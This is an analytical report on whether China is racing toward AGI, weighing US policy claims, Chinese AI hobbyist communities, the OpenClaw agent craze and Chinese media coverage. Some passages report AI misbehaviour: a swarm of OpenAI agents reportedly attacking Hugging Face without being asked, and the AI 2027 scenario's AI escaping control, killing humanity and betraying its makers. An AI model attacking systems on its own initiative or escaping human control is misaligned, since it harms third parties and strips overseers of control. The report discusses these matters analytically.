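# Is China Racing Toward AGI? What Public Discourse, Community Activity and Corporate Signals Can Show

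## What does "racing toward AGI" mean, and why is China said to be doing it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians, executives and policy advisers in the United States have often said that their country and China are racing to build it. That belief reportedly helped to shape US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and American AI companies have used it to argue for public support and lighter regulation. The belief concerns what people in China intend, which can only be inferred from indirect evidence such as speeches, budgets, research papers, product launches and online discussion. Analysts draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, partly because they mean different things by "AGI", "racing" and "China".

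### AGI, superintelligence and racing

Definitions of AGI vary. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of advanced AI, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on China's AI strategy, used a fairly modest one, the theoretical point at which AI systems match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, set a much higher standard in its *2024 Report to Congress*, where AGI means systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what most writers call superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. A Chinese laboratory could be pursuing AGI in the first sense but not the second.

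People in the field use "AGI-pilled" to describe someone who believes that AGI is coming soon and acts on that belief. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, defined the term as the conviction that AI able to surpass humans across essentially all cognitive domains is possible, and likely to arrive within years rather than decades, so that large investment now makes sense. It put OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in this category. The timing is the most important part of the definition. Many people think AGI will exist some day, but an official who expects it in 2060 has little reason to take chips away from factories and hospitals today.

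An actor is racing toward AGI if it believes that AGI is near, gives AGI resources ahead of other aims, and tries to get there before a rival. All three conditions must hold, because each is common enough without the others. A government that wants its firms to outsell American ones but thinks AGI is remote is competing in an industry. A founder who spends everything on AGI but does not care who gets there first has a research ambition. A ministry that gives a little money each to AGI and a dozen other technologies is hedging. The same headline about China's AI ambitions can describe any of these cases.

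Priority is the easiest of the three to check, because a chip that is training one model cannot do anything else at the same time. Belief is harder to check, because people may adjust what they say in speeches and interviews to suit their audience. A chief executive looking for investors has reason to sound more certain than he is, while an official who doesn't want to alarm Washington has reason to sound less certain.

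### Who "China" is

"China" in these arguments covers at least seven groups of people. Xi Jinping and the rest of the party's Politburo set national priorities. Ministries turn those priorities into funding rounds, licences and rules. Local governments compete with one another to attract firms and build data centres. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train the models. Investors, including large state banks, decide which companies can afford to try something expensive. Scientists argue over which technical route leads to AGI, and hundreds of millions of people use the products.

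A group's statements are evidence about that group, but they are evidence about another group only if something links the two, as when a ministry gives a laboratory chips because the laboratory has promised AGI. Such links are easy to suspect in China because the party has great power over private firms. For example, regulators cracked down on Alibaba some years after a premier had publicly praised its founder, Jack Ma. But the power to direct a company does not show that anyone has used it, let alone to pursue AGI.

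### One Chinese term, two readings

Much of the disagreement over official intentions is about how to read one term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It can mean AGI in the sense of human-level AI, or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks, unlike older systems that handled only one, such as recognising faces.

A city plan might contain a sentence like this invented one, 我市将大力发展通用人工智能, "Our city will vigorously develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*." This could mean that the city has committed itself to building a machine with the intellectual range of a human being, or that it wants more local companies to make and use large language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT. The grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a reader has to look at which projects the city goes on to list, how much money it sets aside, and what it expects to have at the end.

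Specialists disagree about which reading should be the default. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the ambiguity is a myth. By their account, Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in English in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They conclude that "both sides are talking the same endgame".

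*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a USCC staff paper, takes the other side. It treats "general AI" as China's own concept, tied to goals such as manufacturing productivity and to industry-specific models. A footnote adds that the term in Chinese documents refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. Oddly, the footnote cites a 2022 CSET report whose lead author was Hannas.

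The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, since they could describe different documents. A computer scientist who writes "AGI" in brackets probably means what Goertzel meant, but a provincial plan that promises general AI for hospitals and traffic management probably doesn't. The bracketed acronym is also weaker evidence than Hannas and Chang suggest, because if Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably, the acronym may have picked up the looser Chinese meaning. ChinaTalk describes a similar ambiguity in the top leadership's language. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and a later article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as the opposite of specialised AI. The term alone therefore doesn't show whether its user believes in AGI.

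### Who says China is racing, and what they want

The boldest official proposal came in November 2024, when the USCC's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to an AGI capability. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top grade in a system that gives defence orders priority with suppliers. All 12 members voted for the report.

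The recommendation itself contains no claim about a Chinese AGI programme. In describing Chinese strategy, the report's introduction lists AI last among the sectors that Beijing wants to dominate, after semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics. That account is of broad industrial ambition, and it does not establish either the belief or the priority that a race to AGI would require.

Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February. That November, the new annual report led instead with a programme to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Luong's paper of March 2026 moves further from the original picture, arguing that China has "a fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is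 won", through adoption everywhere and constant iteration instead of a single breakthrough model. She leaves open whether Chinese leaders prefer this approach or have adapted to a shortage of chips. The distinction matters because, if the shortage is the reason, China might race toward AGI once it had enough chips.

Another worry in Congress is dependence on Chinese AI. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make the world rely on them. China could be pursuing that strategy even if nobody in Beijing expects AGI this century.

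American companies have used the race argument to advance their own interests. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by the same year. That goal predates ChatGPT by five years and concerns AI in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke record that companies have used such claims to ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to regulation by US states, and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI has said that "America loses" without these.

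Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful argument and, unusually, calls for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement that includes China.

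Competition with China limits the second step. If American laboratories were eight months ahead, they could spend up to eight months on extra safety work and still be level with their Chinese competitors. If they delayed any longer, Amodei argues, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. He therefore wants democracies to keep the lead "as large as possible", and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the means he favours: withholding advanced chips, cracking down on chip smuggling, and stopping unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

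This argument requires only that Chinese developers be close behind and keep advancing, which they would do for commercial reasons even without racing toward AGI. Their intent still affects how tight the limit is. A laboratory that advances partly by learning from American models would presumably slow somewhat if progress on those models slowed, whereas one determined to reach AGI first would use the slowdown to press ahead.

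No one seems to know how large a lead would be enough. When Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington in late 2026, she found no clear answer, though the policies implied "the larger, the better". She thinks the fear of losing feeds on selective evidence, with China's stated ambitions mistaken for achievements. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the present US lead at six to nine months, with about seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in computing power at ninefold and concludes that the country appears to have room to slow down.

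President Trump drew the opposite lesson from the same rivalry and rejected calls to slow down, reasoning that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

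### The case against

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think this whole story is powerful but misleading. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they write, doubt that AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and it is unclear whether they even want it. They want the adoption of AI to bring economic growth and help China move away from low-cost exports, and the government's AI Plus programme promotes that adoption across the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Manhattan-type project.

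In their account, American companies are racing each other to AGI, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The companies cite China when they lobby against regulation, and the winner-takes-all framing makes it harder to cooperate with Beijing on safety. Both authors would like more of that cooperation.

The lobbying does not refute the claim, because a company can profit from a claim that is true. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also judge the American race by its companies but the Chinese one mostly by its government, even though they describe the Trump administration as fairly sceptical about AGI. Neither government was racing toward AGI when the essay was written. The comparison between companies is less clear, because the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI say that AGI is their aim. The essay's case is strongest on the party leadership, where others agree. Kyle Chan (2026),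 a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a tool.

### ChinaTalk's Believer and Skeptic

The 2025 ChinaTalk article, published anonymously, is the fullest early attempt to set the two cases against each other. It presents a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. They argue first about policymakers and whether the success of DeepSeek's cheap, capable models in early 2025 changed officials' minds, then about companies and their investors, and finally about chips.

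The Believer almost always cites a striking signal, and the Skeptic questions how much it shows. When the Believer points to DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Xi Jinping, the Skeptic replies that Xi meets many technology companies and that hardware makers got the best seats at that meeting. When the Believer cites founders who promise AGI, the Skeptic cites investors who want quick returns and funding far below what American laboratories receive.

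The most relevant exchange is about chips. The Believer says that Chinese firms would build giant clusters of processors if US export controls did not keep them from getting the best ones. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small and often idle sites. On this view, China lacks conviction. The point is good but not decisive. The chips could be scattered because many companies and local governments each bought their own, and low spending can come from a lack of money as well as from doubt.

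ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic, most firmly on government policy, where it finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon and no central project to build it. It credits the Believer with showing that momentum had grown after DeepSeek. It also says its own question wrongly assumes "a monolith where none exists", because some founders dream of AGI while officials look for practical gains.

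The author notes that the arguments date from early 2025 and concern only what Chinese actors were trying to do, not whether China could reach AGI through its own research, espionage or other means. The author also says it would count against the article's conclusion if the government or major investors radically concentrated resources while changing their tone in public.

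## What do Chinese AI community platforms show?

Millions of people in China use AI tools, share tutorials and build small programs with them, and some of this activity carries the AGI label. The biggest example is Way to AGI, a Chinese-language wiki whose community claims 8 million members. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, a 2025 study of the site, Qian found very little about AGI on it and concluded that for Chinese hobbyists the term stands for "Western tech aura and a desire for quick money". An analyst in Washington who came across the site could easily mistake it for a mass movement of people expecting AGI.

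### The wiki and its numbers

The site began in April 2023 as a shared document on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, which is offered abroad as Lark. Users can upload documents, announce events and comment on one another's posts. By 2025 the wiki held hundreds of documents, on topics from Nvidia chips to ways of making money.

Qian reports over 2 million unique visitors and 4.5 million views of the front page. For scale, she notes that Wikipedia's article on AGI received about 2.1 million views over the same period. The comparison slightly overstates interest in AGI among the wiki's visitors, since people can open the front page to look for a tutorial without caring about AGI.

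The community also claims 200,000 "active developers", but Qian tells readers to treat that figure with caution. She thinks it probably includes people who make videos, audio or images with AI, or who build things with tools that need little or no programming. The membership figure also calls for caution. If it and the visitor count are both right, most members have never opened the wiki, so a "member" may be someone who follows an account or once joined a chat group. KrASIA's *From a shared doc to nine million members*, an interview with the founder from around the same time, puts membership a million higher. No outsider seems to have checked either membership figure.

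### What Qian counted

Qian looked at the people and sources the wiki presents as admirable. One page ranks 26 "AI leaders" and quotes each of them. Only two of the quotations discuss AGI, and the others are mostly about commercial promise and industry trends. Even Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese advocate of AGI, is quoted on how open source helps a company's business and reputation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman lead the ranking, and the highest-ranked person based in China is Baidu's Robin Li, in ninth place. At least 23 of the 26 had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, so the compiler probably borrowed from American rankings.

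The wiki also recommends 129 foreign sources and stars 24 of them as essential. *Stratechery*, a newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies, comes first, and about a third of the starred sources are about investment. Qian found that only three of the 129 were explicitly about AGI: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the AI safety institute MIRI; Ben Goertzel; and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. She considered Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, close to the subject.

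These figures depend on how broadly one counts. Hassabis has long described AGI as DeepMind's goal, and a more generous count would include him and Sutskever, and perhaps the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who often asks his guests when AGI will arrive. But even three times Qian's count would be only 7% of the list.

Among the hundreds of documents, she found two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author. The first, a review of 2023, never explains what AGI is. A short section on the road to AGI predicts that GPT-5 will come out in 2024 with abilities close to AGI, and five detailed sections on trends and business opportunities follow. The second, a forecast for 2024, is about 75% business and 20% geopolitics. The author discusses who might control AGI only after that, and soon drops the subject, writing that there is "no point simply talking about this problem".

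Qian takes the two articles as proof of how little the community cares about AGI, but they can also be read differently. The writer who expected near-AGI in 2024 had as short a timeline as almost anyone in Silicon Valley, and he responded by writing about products and investment. He seems to have believed that AGI was near but not that anyone should put it ahead of other aims.

Some members attempted more serious work, translating DeepMind papers and writing about the idea of an "agent" in ancient Greek philosophy. In mid-2023 they started a database of research papers on AI agents, with abstracts in Chinese, but had abandoned it by December. They also compiled a handbook of AI laws from around the world, but stopped updating the foreign sections in late 2023 and the Chinese one in mid-2024. That part of the wiki has since moved toward copyright advice and hints of paid legal help. Qian blames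 the appeal of content that makes money. She may be right, but volunteers in other countries also abandon translation projects, and neither the database nor the handbook was specifically about AGI.

### From tutorial to contest to paid course

The wiki's first guides for newcomers are about ChatGPT. They explain how to register a Google account, add a credit card and use a VPN, which people in China need to reach the service. Six of the seven "must-read" introductory documents are translations from English, and the seventh explains 20 AI concepts through metaphors of two or three sentences each. Other beginners' material includes a promise to teach Python in 20 minutes to people with no coding experience and, surprisingly, a comparison of 38 Nvidia chips.

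The newcomer then picks a specialism, such as AI drawing, video, music or agents. An agent is usually a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, but on the wiki the word covers almost anything, including ordinary chatbots. The guides show how to build one on Coze, a ByteDance platform, by typing a few lines of description. Typical results are a language tutor or a tool that drafts sales emails from company profiles.

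Small community contests last between a few hours and a day. Experienced developers judge them, and the winner gets a virtual certificate for "the coolest AI agent". The larger AI Agent Olympics 2025 offered a prize of 15,000 yuan (about $2,100) and publicity on the social networks Weibo and Rednote, which co-hosted it with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), a laboratory that says it is pursuing AGI. Way to AGI was a guest partner. Yet Qian found no mention of AGI on the contest's website. The organisers wrote that the rights to intelligence should belong to humankind and not to any corporation, which does not suggest a national race.

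According to their profiles, many members are prompt engineers, product managers or software developers. Others have worked as graphic designers, visual editors or estate agents, jobs that Qian describes as exposed to AI and hit hard by China's weak economy.

The last stage is earning money from what one has learned, and some experienced members do this by selling lessons. They offer free introductions, where they stress how easily a beginner can profit from agents, then charge for the core lessons. One member recommended a course costing up to 5,000 yuan (about $700), a third of the Olympics prize money, and compared it to paying for a gym instead of exercising at home. Qian suspects that this member ran the course herself.

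### The founder's account

By contrast, the wiki's founder, who goes by AJ, says in the KrASIA interview that ChatGPT made her feel that AGI "might actually be within reach". She calls herself a "hardcore accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. She started the document because she didn't want good information to disappear under paid courses, and she has refused to charge for it. When a stranger repackaged the community's material as an exclusive course, members reported him until he had to stop.

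The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. AJ's rule forbids people to copy or resell the wiki, but she encourages members to earn a living from what they learn, so a teacher can charge for her own lessons without breaking the rule. AJ may well believe in AGI, and her belief gave the site its name, but it did not determine what people came to read there.

ByteDance gains from the community too. When AJ held the first simultaneous meetups in March 2024, she chose five cities where the company had offices, and its staff lent her meeting rooms. By June 2025 the meetups had spread to 37 cities. Every tutorial on the wiki brings people to Feishu, and many also lead them to Coze. The company would have reason to welcome that traffic even if nobody there expected AGI.

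### What the study can support

Qian examined one site at one point in time, and another reader might have classified its contents differently. She says Anthropic's Claude did the initial sorting of the recommended sources and a person checked some of it. She also suspects that a few of the wiki's founders compile the ranking of AI leaders. If so, it reflects their preferences, not those of the 8 million members. The wiki also includes only what people chose to add, and members may talk about AGI constantly in private chats, which she did not study.

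Qian also doesn't compare Chinese hobbyists with English-speaking ones, though she supplies the figures to do so. When she wrote, Reddit's AGI forum had 82,000 members and its ChatGPT forum had 11.2 million. English-speaking hobbyists, too, mostly want to talk about the product. Yet some American laboratories do believe that AGI is near and spend accordingly, so hobbyists' lack of interest in AGI is weak evidence about the laboratories in their country. The study is good evidence on its own subject, which is what "AGI" means to people learning to use AI tools.

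### Engineers who read other sites

The people who train models may not use such platforms. Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* is an interview with an engineer, identified only as H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He starts the day on X and debates on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have argued about superintelligence for more than a decade. After ChatGPT appeared, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers, because he felt Chinese social media offered only recycled opinions.

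H still thinks Zhihu is the only place left in China for public technical discussion, a "least-worst option" after the decline of Weibo. He says that Chinese teams announce their breakthroughs on X because strangers there will contradict them, while in China hardly anyone criticises a famous scientist or executive. If he is right, Chinese engineers' English posts are a better first source on their views of AGI than a wiki for beginners.

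H views his colleagues much as Qian views hobbyists. He could name perhaps only Liang Wenfeng as "someone genuinely committed to AGI". He sees Liang's conviction in DeepSeek's technical choices, especially its pursuit of "sparse" models, which use only part of the network at a time, much as the brain does. He adds that people in Chinese AI work hard but rarely stop to ask what the technology fundamentally is.

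This is one man's impression, and Afra Wang led him toward it. She first said that few people in China seem to believe in AGI, by which she meant superintelligence, and that executives use the term for prestige and subsidies. When she asked whether he agreed, he said "Completely." She met him while travelling with American technology writers, who were likely to meet engineers comfortable in English. She assumes that "countless versions of H" exist, but acknowledges the limits of a single voice. H clearly knows the arguments about superintelligence, though, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain why he finds so few believers around him.

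### The AGI Bar

Hobbyists and laboratory staff do mix at the AGI Bar in Beijing. The bar opened in 2025 in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, and a Shanghai branch followed only in June 2026, according to *Beijing’s AGI bar serves AI with its drinks* (2026), a Reuters report in Inside Retail Asia. Qian opens her study with the bar as an example of AGI as a business buzzword, but places it in Shanghai. The owner, Song De, is an independent AI developer. He says people from competing laboratories sit at the same tables and discuss the industry, and Z.ai has held parties there.

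The signature drink, also named AGI, is a 9.9-yuan ($1.50) glass of foam. Customers can use a DeepSeek model for free, running on two computers in the bar. A screen cycles through job openings at AI companies, according to The Next Web's *A Beijing bar swapped free Wi-Fi for free DeepSeek tokens*. The bar loses money, and Song says he gives away at least ten times as many drinks as he sells.

Song also believes that AI matters more than the Industrial Revolution, and people in a profession often joke about things they believe, so the foam doesn't prove that nobody there takes AGI seriously. Afra Wang visited too, and the owner she met claimed to know how Chinese AI companies operate beneath the surface. She couldn't verify this and wondered how much he had to do with the companies that build models. The bar does show that engineers from rival firms meet and gossip, and that many are interested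 in their next job.

### The lobster craze

In early 2026, a much more visible wave of enthusiasm formed around OpenClaw, and it had nothing to do with the term AGI. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It can open applications, book flights and organise email on its user's computer. Its logo is a red lobster, so people in China called setting it up and training it "raising a lobster". CNA's *China’s ‘lobster’ craze* reports that about 1,000 people came to an installation session near Baidu's headquarters on 11 March. The queue at a similar event at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen included schoolchildren and retirees. No official figures exist for how many people used the program.

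The users Reuters interviewed for TechCentral's *OpenClaw fever grips China* had modest aims. A 60-year-old retired electronics worker wanted to organise his specialised knowledge, and another visitor hoped to start a side business in retirement. Neither talked about AGI. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Reuters that the craze "directly coincides" with what the government wants from AI Plus.

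City governments created some of the demand by offering free computing credits and cash rewards for OpenClaw ventures, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* describes. Some promised "one-person companies" subsidies of more than $2 million a year. Meanwhile, government agencies, brokerages and universities banned their staff from installing the program after regulators warned about its security.

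It also faded quickly. By September a Chinese technology outlet was calling the lobster a "relic of the past", according to Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026), which attributed the decline to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of running it. By then, more copies of OpenClaw were in use in the United States than in China. The March queues were a poor measure of lasting Chinese enthusiasm.

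Anxiety about work probably explains part of the craze. Thorbecke, in *China’s AI lobster craze comes with claws*, quotes an analyst who described it as "grassroots career panic, turbocharged by companies with something to sell". She points to persistently high youth unemployment and a graduating class larger than the population of Belgium. The designers and estate agents in the Way to AGI contests fit this explanation, but the retirees don't. A retired aviation engineer in the Tencent queue said he had come to "keep up with the times". None of these writers surveyed the users, so we can't tell how much of the demand came from fear and how much from curiosity.

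Tens of thousands of OpenClaw textbooks sold within a month, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Yuan Guoxing, a technology blogger, calculated that running the program required either a small Mac, for at least 4,300 yuan (about $620), or a rented server, for 50 to 200 yuan a month. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, added 30 to 80 yuan a month, and that was for light use of cheap Chinese models. He joked that people thought they had hired an employee who worked around the clock, but found themselves working desperately to feed it. Sellers on Chinese shopping sites charged 20 to 299 yuan to install the program. By April, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026), the same trade was making money by removing it and recovering files it had deleted.

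The larger companies profited from usage. Tencent launched a compatible agent, and its shares surged. Zhipu raised the token price of its new model for OpenClaw by 20%. An agent uses far more computing power than a chatbot, so each new user gave these firms a reason to want more chips, whether or not their managers expected AGI.

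## How do the media and the Chinese public talk about AGI?

OpenClaw's users said little about AGI, but Chinese readers can find plenty about it in the news. Party newspapers have carried warnings from American researchers that AI could wipe out humanity, and a technology columnist has compared superintelligence to a secret kung fu manual. It is hard to tell from this whether China is racing toward AGI. Chinese editors also leave things out, and outsiders can rarely tell why.

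### Party papers, portals and personal accounts

Party and state outlets are the top tier of Chinese news media. *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper, and the tabloid *Global Times* belongs to it, as La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) explains. *Guangming Daily*, the party's paper for intellectuals, runs the website Guangming Online, and *China Daily* is written in English for foreign readers. A signed article by a minister, or one in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, is much stronger evidence of the leadership's position than a *Global Times* editorial.

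Commercial media include portals such as Sina and Tencent News, technology sites such as DoNews, and specialist outlets that publish through public accounts on the messaging app WeChat. Chinese rules reserve original political reporting for licensed, state-controlled organisations, so the portals rely heavily on articles from other publishers. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, is livelier than the traditional state press but works under the same regulators. Individuals write on personal blogs, Zhihu and Weibo or post videos on Bilibili.

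Censorship affects each layer differently. Party editors follow the official line, so their articles show what the authorities are content to have people read, which may not be what officials believe. Commercial editors can lose an account or a job for printing the wrong thing, so they often cut risky passages without being told to. An omission in a commercial article could therefore come from an order or from the editor's own caution. Bloggers take more risks, but they speak only for themselves, and censors may delete their boldest posts before researchers find them.

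Outlets also repost each other's articles, so counting outlets would overestimate how many newsrooms had formed a view. In September 2026, the official Sina account of *Beijing Daily* reposted a *Global Times* piece, and Guangming Online reposted another that summarized an Axios report.

### How Chinese outlets covered *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was a good test of these habits because it is about both AGI and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in early April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence within a couple of years. China starts taking AGI seriously in mid-2026, centralizes its AI research around the fictional DeepCent and steals OpenBrain's model. Rivalry pushes both countries to cut corners on safety. In one ending, AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the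 other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and strikes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. The scenario also includes plots against the Communist Party.

Soon afterwards, researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for coverage, concentrating on 4 to 7 April. They analysed nine items: an article that ran on two mainstream sites, a Zhihu thread, two Bilibili videos and five blog or portal posts. Some writers treated the scenario as a serious forecast, and others as scaremongering or science fiction. Many items described only the technical path to superhuman AI and left out China, DeepCent and the race.

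The mainstream article came from a specialist AI outlet whose name means "New Intelligence Era". It appeared on WeChat less than a day after the scenario came out, then on Sina Finance and The Paper. The outlet announced in its headline that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article's timeline put AGI in July 2027 and had an AI consolidating its power by December, with humans only months from losing control of their future. The timeline left out all the scenario's entries about China. The writer also quoted critics who thought the forecast unscientific.

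So a mainstream Chinese reader could learn that a former OpenAI researcher expected AGI in two years and feared what would follow. Evidently neither AGI nor human extinction was a forbidden subject. The writer or an editor removed China's part in the story, which included Chinese espionage and a coup against the party. A cautious editor would cut that material whatever Beijing thought about AGI.

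Zhihu users were much franker. The thread drew 155,480 views and more than 36 answers, and many objected to the scenario's portrayal of China as the villain. Some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One user thought it deserved attention because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up, and another asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by his figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line toward the United States. The commenters cited the English original and the arguments of Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, so they seem not to have needed a Chinese summary.

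The other items had tiny audiences. One of the most faithful summaries called the scenario "a science fiction article", which may have helped its author to mention model theft and Taiwan. Only 24 people had viewed it two weeks later. Another blogger covered the stolen model and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, and nicknamed China "East Big". He published on WordPress, which is hard to use from inside China, so he may live outside the country. A writer on Tencent News left out the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, adding that it had surely done so ahead of schedule.

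Some of the gaps may have nothing to do with politics. One Bilibili user posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast about the scenario, with Chinese subtitles. The upload ended before the parts on the race with China and on AI that escapes control. The researchers suspected an editorial choice, but he may just have stopped subtitling. Several items also gave the same wrong page count for the document, 76 instead of 71. If the writers were copying from one another, they may have copied a version that already left China out, so what looks like several decisions to censor may have been one.

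The researchers warned against reading too much into the mainstream article. They couldn't tell whether a nervous writer, an editor, a publisher's rules or an order from above had shaped it. They also noted that people in China could still open the *AI 2027* website without a VPN. Chinese censors care most about material that could bring crowds together, so they may have left the site alone because few people were interested in it.

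They did propose using censorship as a signal in future. If Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they expected more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, more uniform opinions at home, and an official message about China's AI capabilities and ambitions. These signs would be easy to monitor, but each could have another cause. For example, a government might suppress stories about superintelligence because it feared panic over jobs. A government that was racing might also prefer to say nothing and leave foreign websites unblocked.

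### September 2026: doomsday and the "Cold War script"

Party outlets covered the same themes much more openly in September 2026. On 8 September, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *Global Times* summarised the report, and Guangming Online reposted the summary on 10 September. Cowhig (2026) translated the opening in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The headline, "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'", is followed by a statement that AI might destroy humanity "in the future". The text beneath specifies this decade and includes the researchers' caveat that the danger was not yet imminent.

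The coverage turned hostile three days later, after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. *Global Times* responded on 13 September with an article headlined, in translation, "Taking aim at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script", which Beijing Daily reproduced as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The article begins by saying that the essay seems to call for "anti-involution", the Chinese term for ending self-defeating competition. It then accuses Amodei of trying to choke China first and negotiate afterwards.

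A *Global Times* piece accepts that rapid progress has created a real danger of losing control of AI, one that all of humanity shares, and argues that shutting China out would make it worse. It accuses Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", in the English wording carried by NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The piece describes China as one of the largest and most open suppliers in the world's AI industry, too important to leave out. The Chinese text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and it expresses no ambition for China to reach AGI first.

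China's objections to chip controls and its demands for a seat in global talks are weak evidence that it has no ambition to reach AGI first. A government racing toward AGI would do both, and so would one that only wanted its companies to sell more AI.

The following day, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) republished a longer *Global Times* report, which noted that Amodei had mentioned China 12 times. The report quoted Liu Shaoshan, who directs embodied AI research at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei. He said that technology companies have reason to exaggerate how powerful, mysterious and dangerous AI is, since an AI company that looks like "strategic infrastructure" gains political importance and a higher valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap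 Chinese open-source models. The report also quoted similar suspicions from The Atlantic and the BBC.

The report misleadingly quotes Amodei as saying that China has "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". His argument assumes that the United States is ahead, so he presumably meant the most advanced outside the democracies.

*China Daily* made the commercial argument for foreign readers. Its article, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, says the American companies want to blunt China's advance, win friendly policy at home and keep investors excited. It compares their proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Unlike the *Global Times* editorial, *China Daily* speaks of an "AI race", but it objects to treating the race as zero-sum and asks China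 and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

Writers further from the party leadership were more willing to take Amodei's fears seriously. Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times*, thought the appeal reflected both rising danger and continued hostility to China, according to World Journal's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」*. In his view, American companies were struggling with safety, computing power and energy while cheaper Chinese models caught up.

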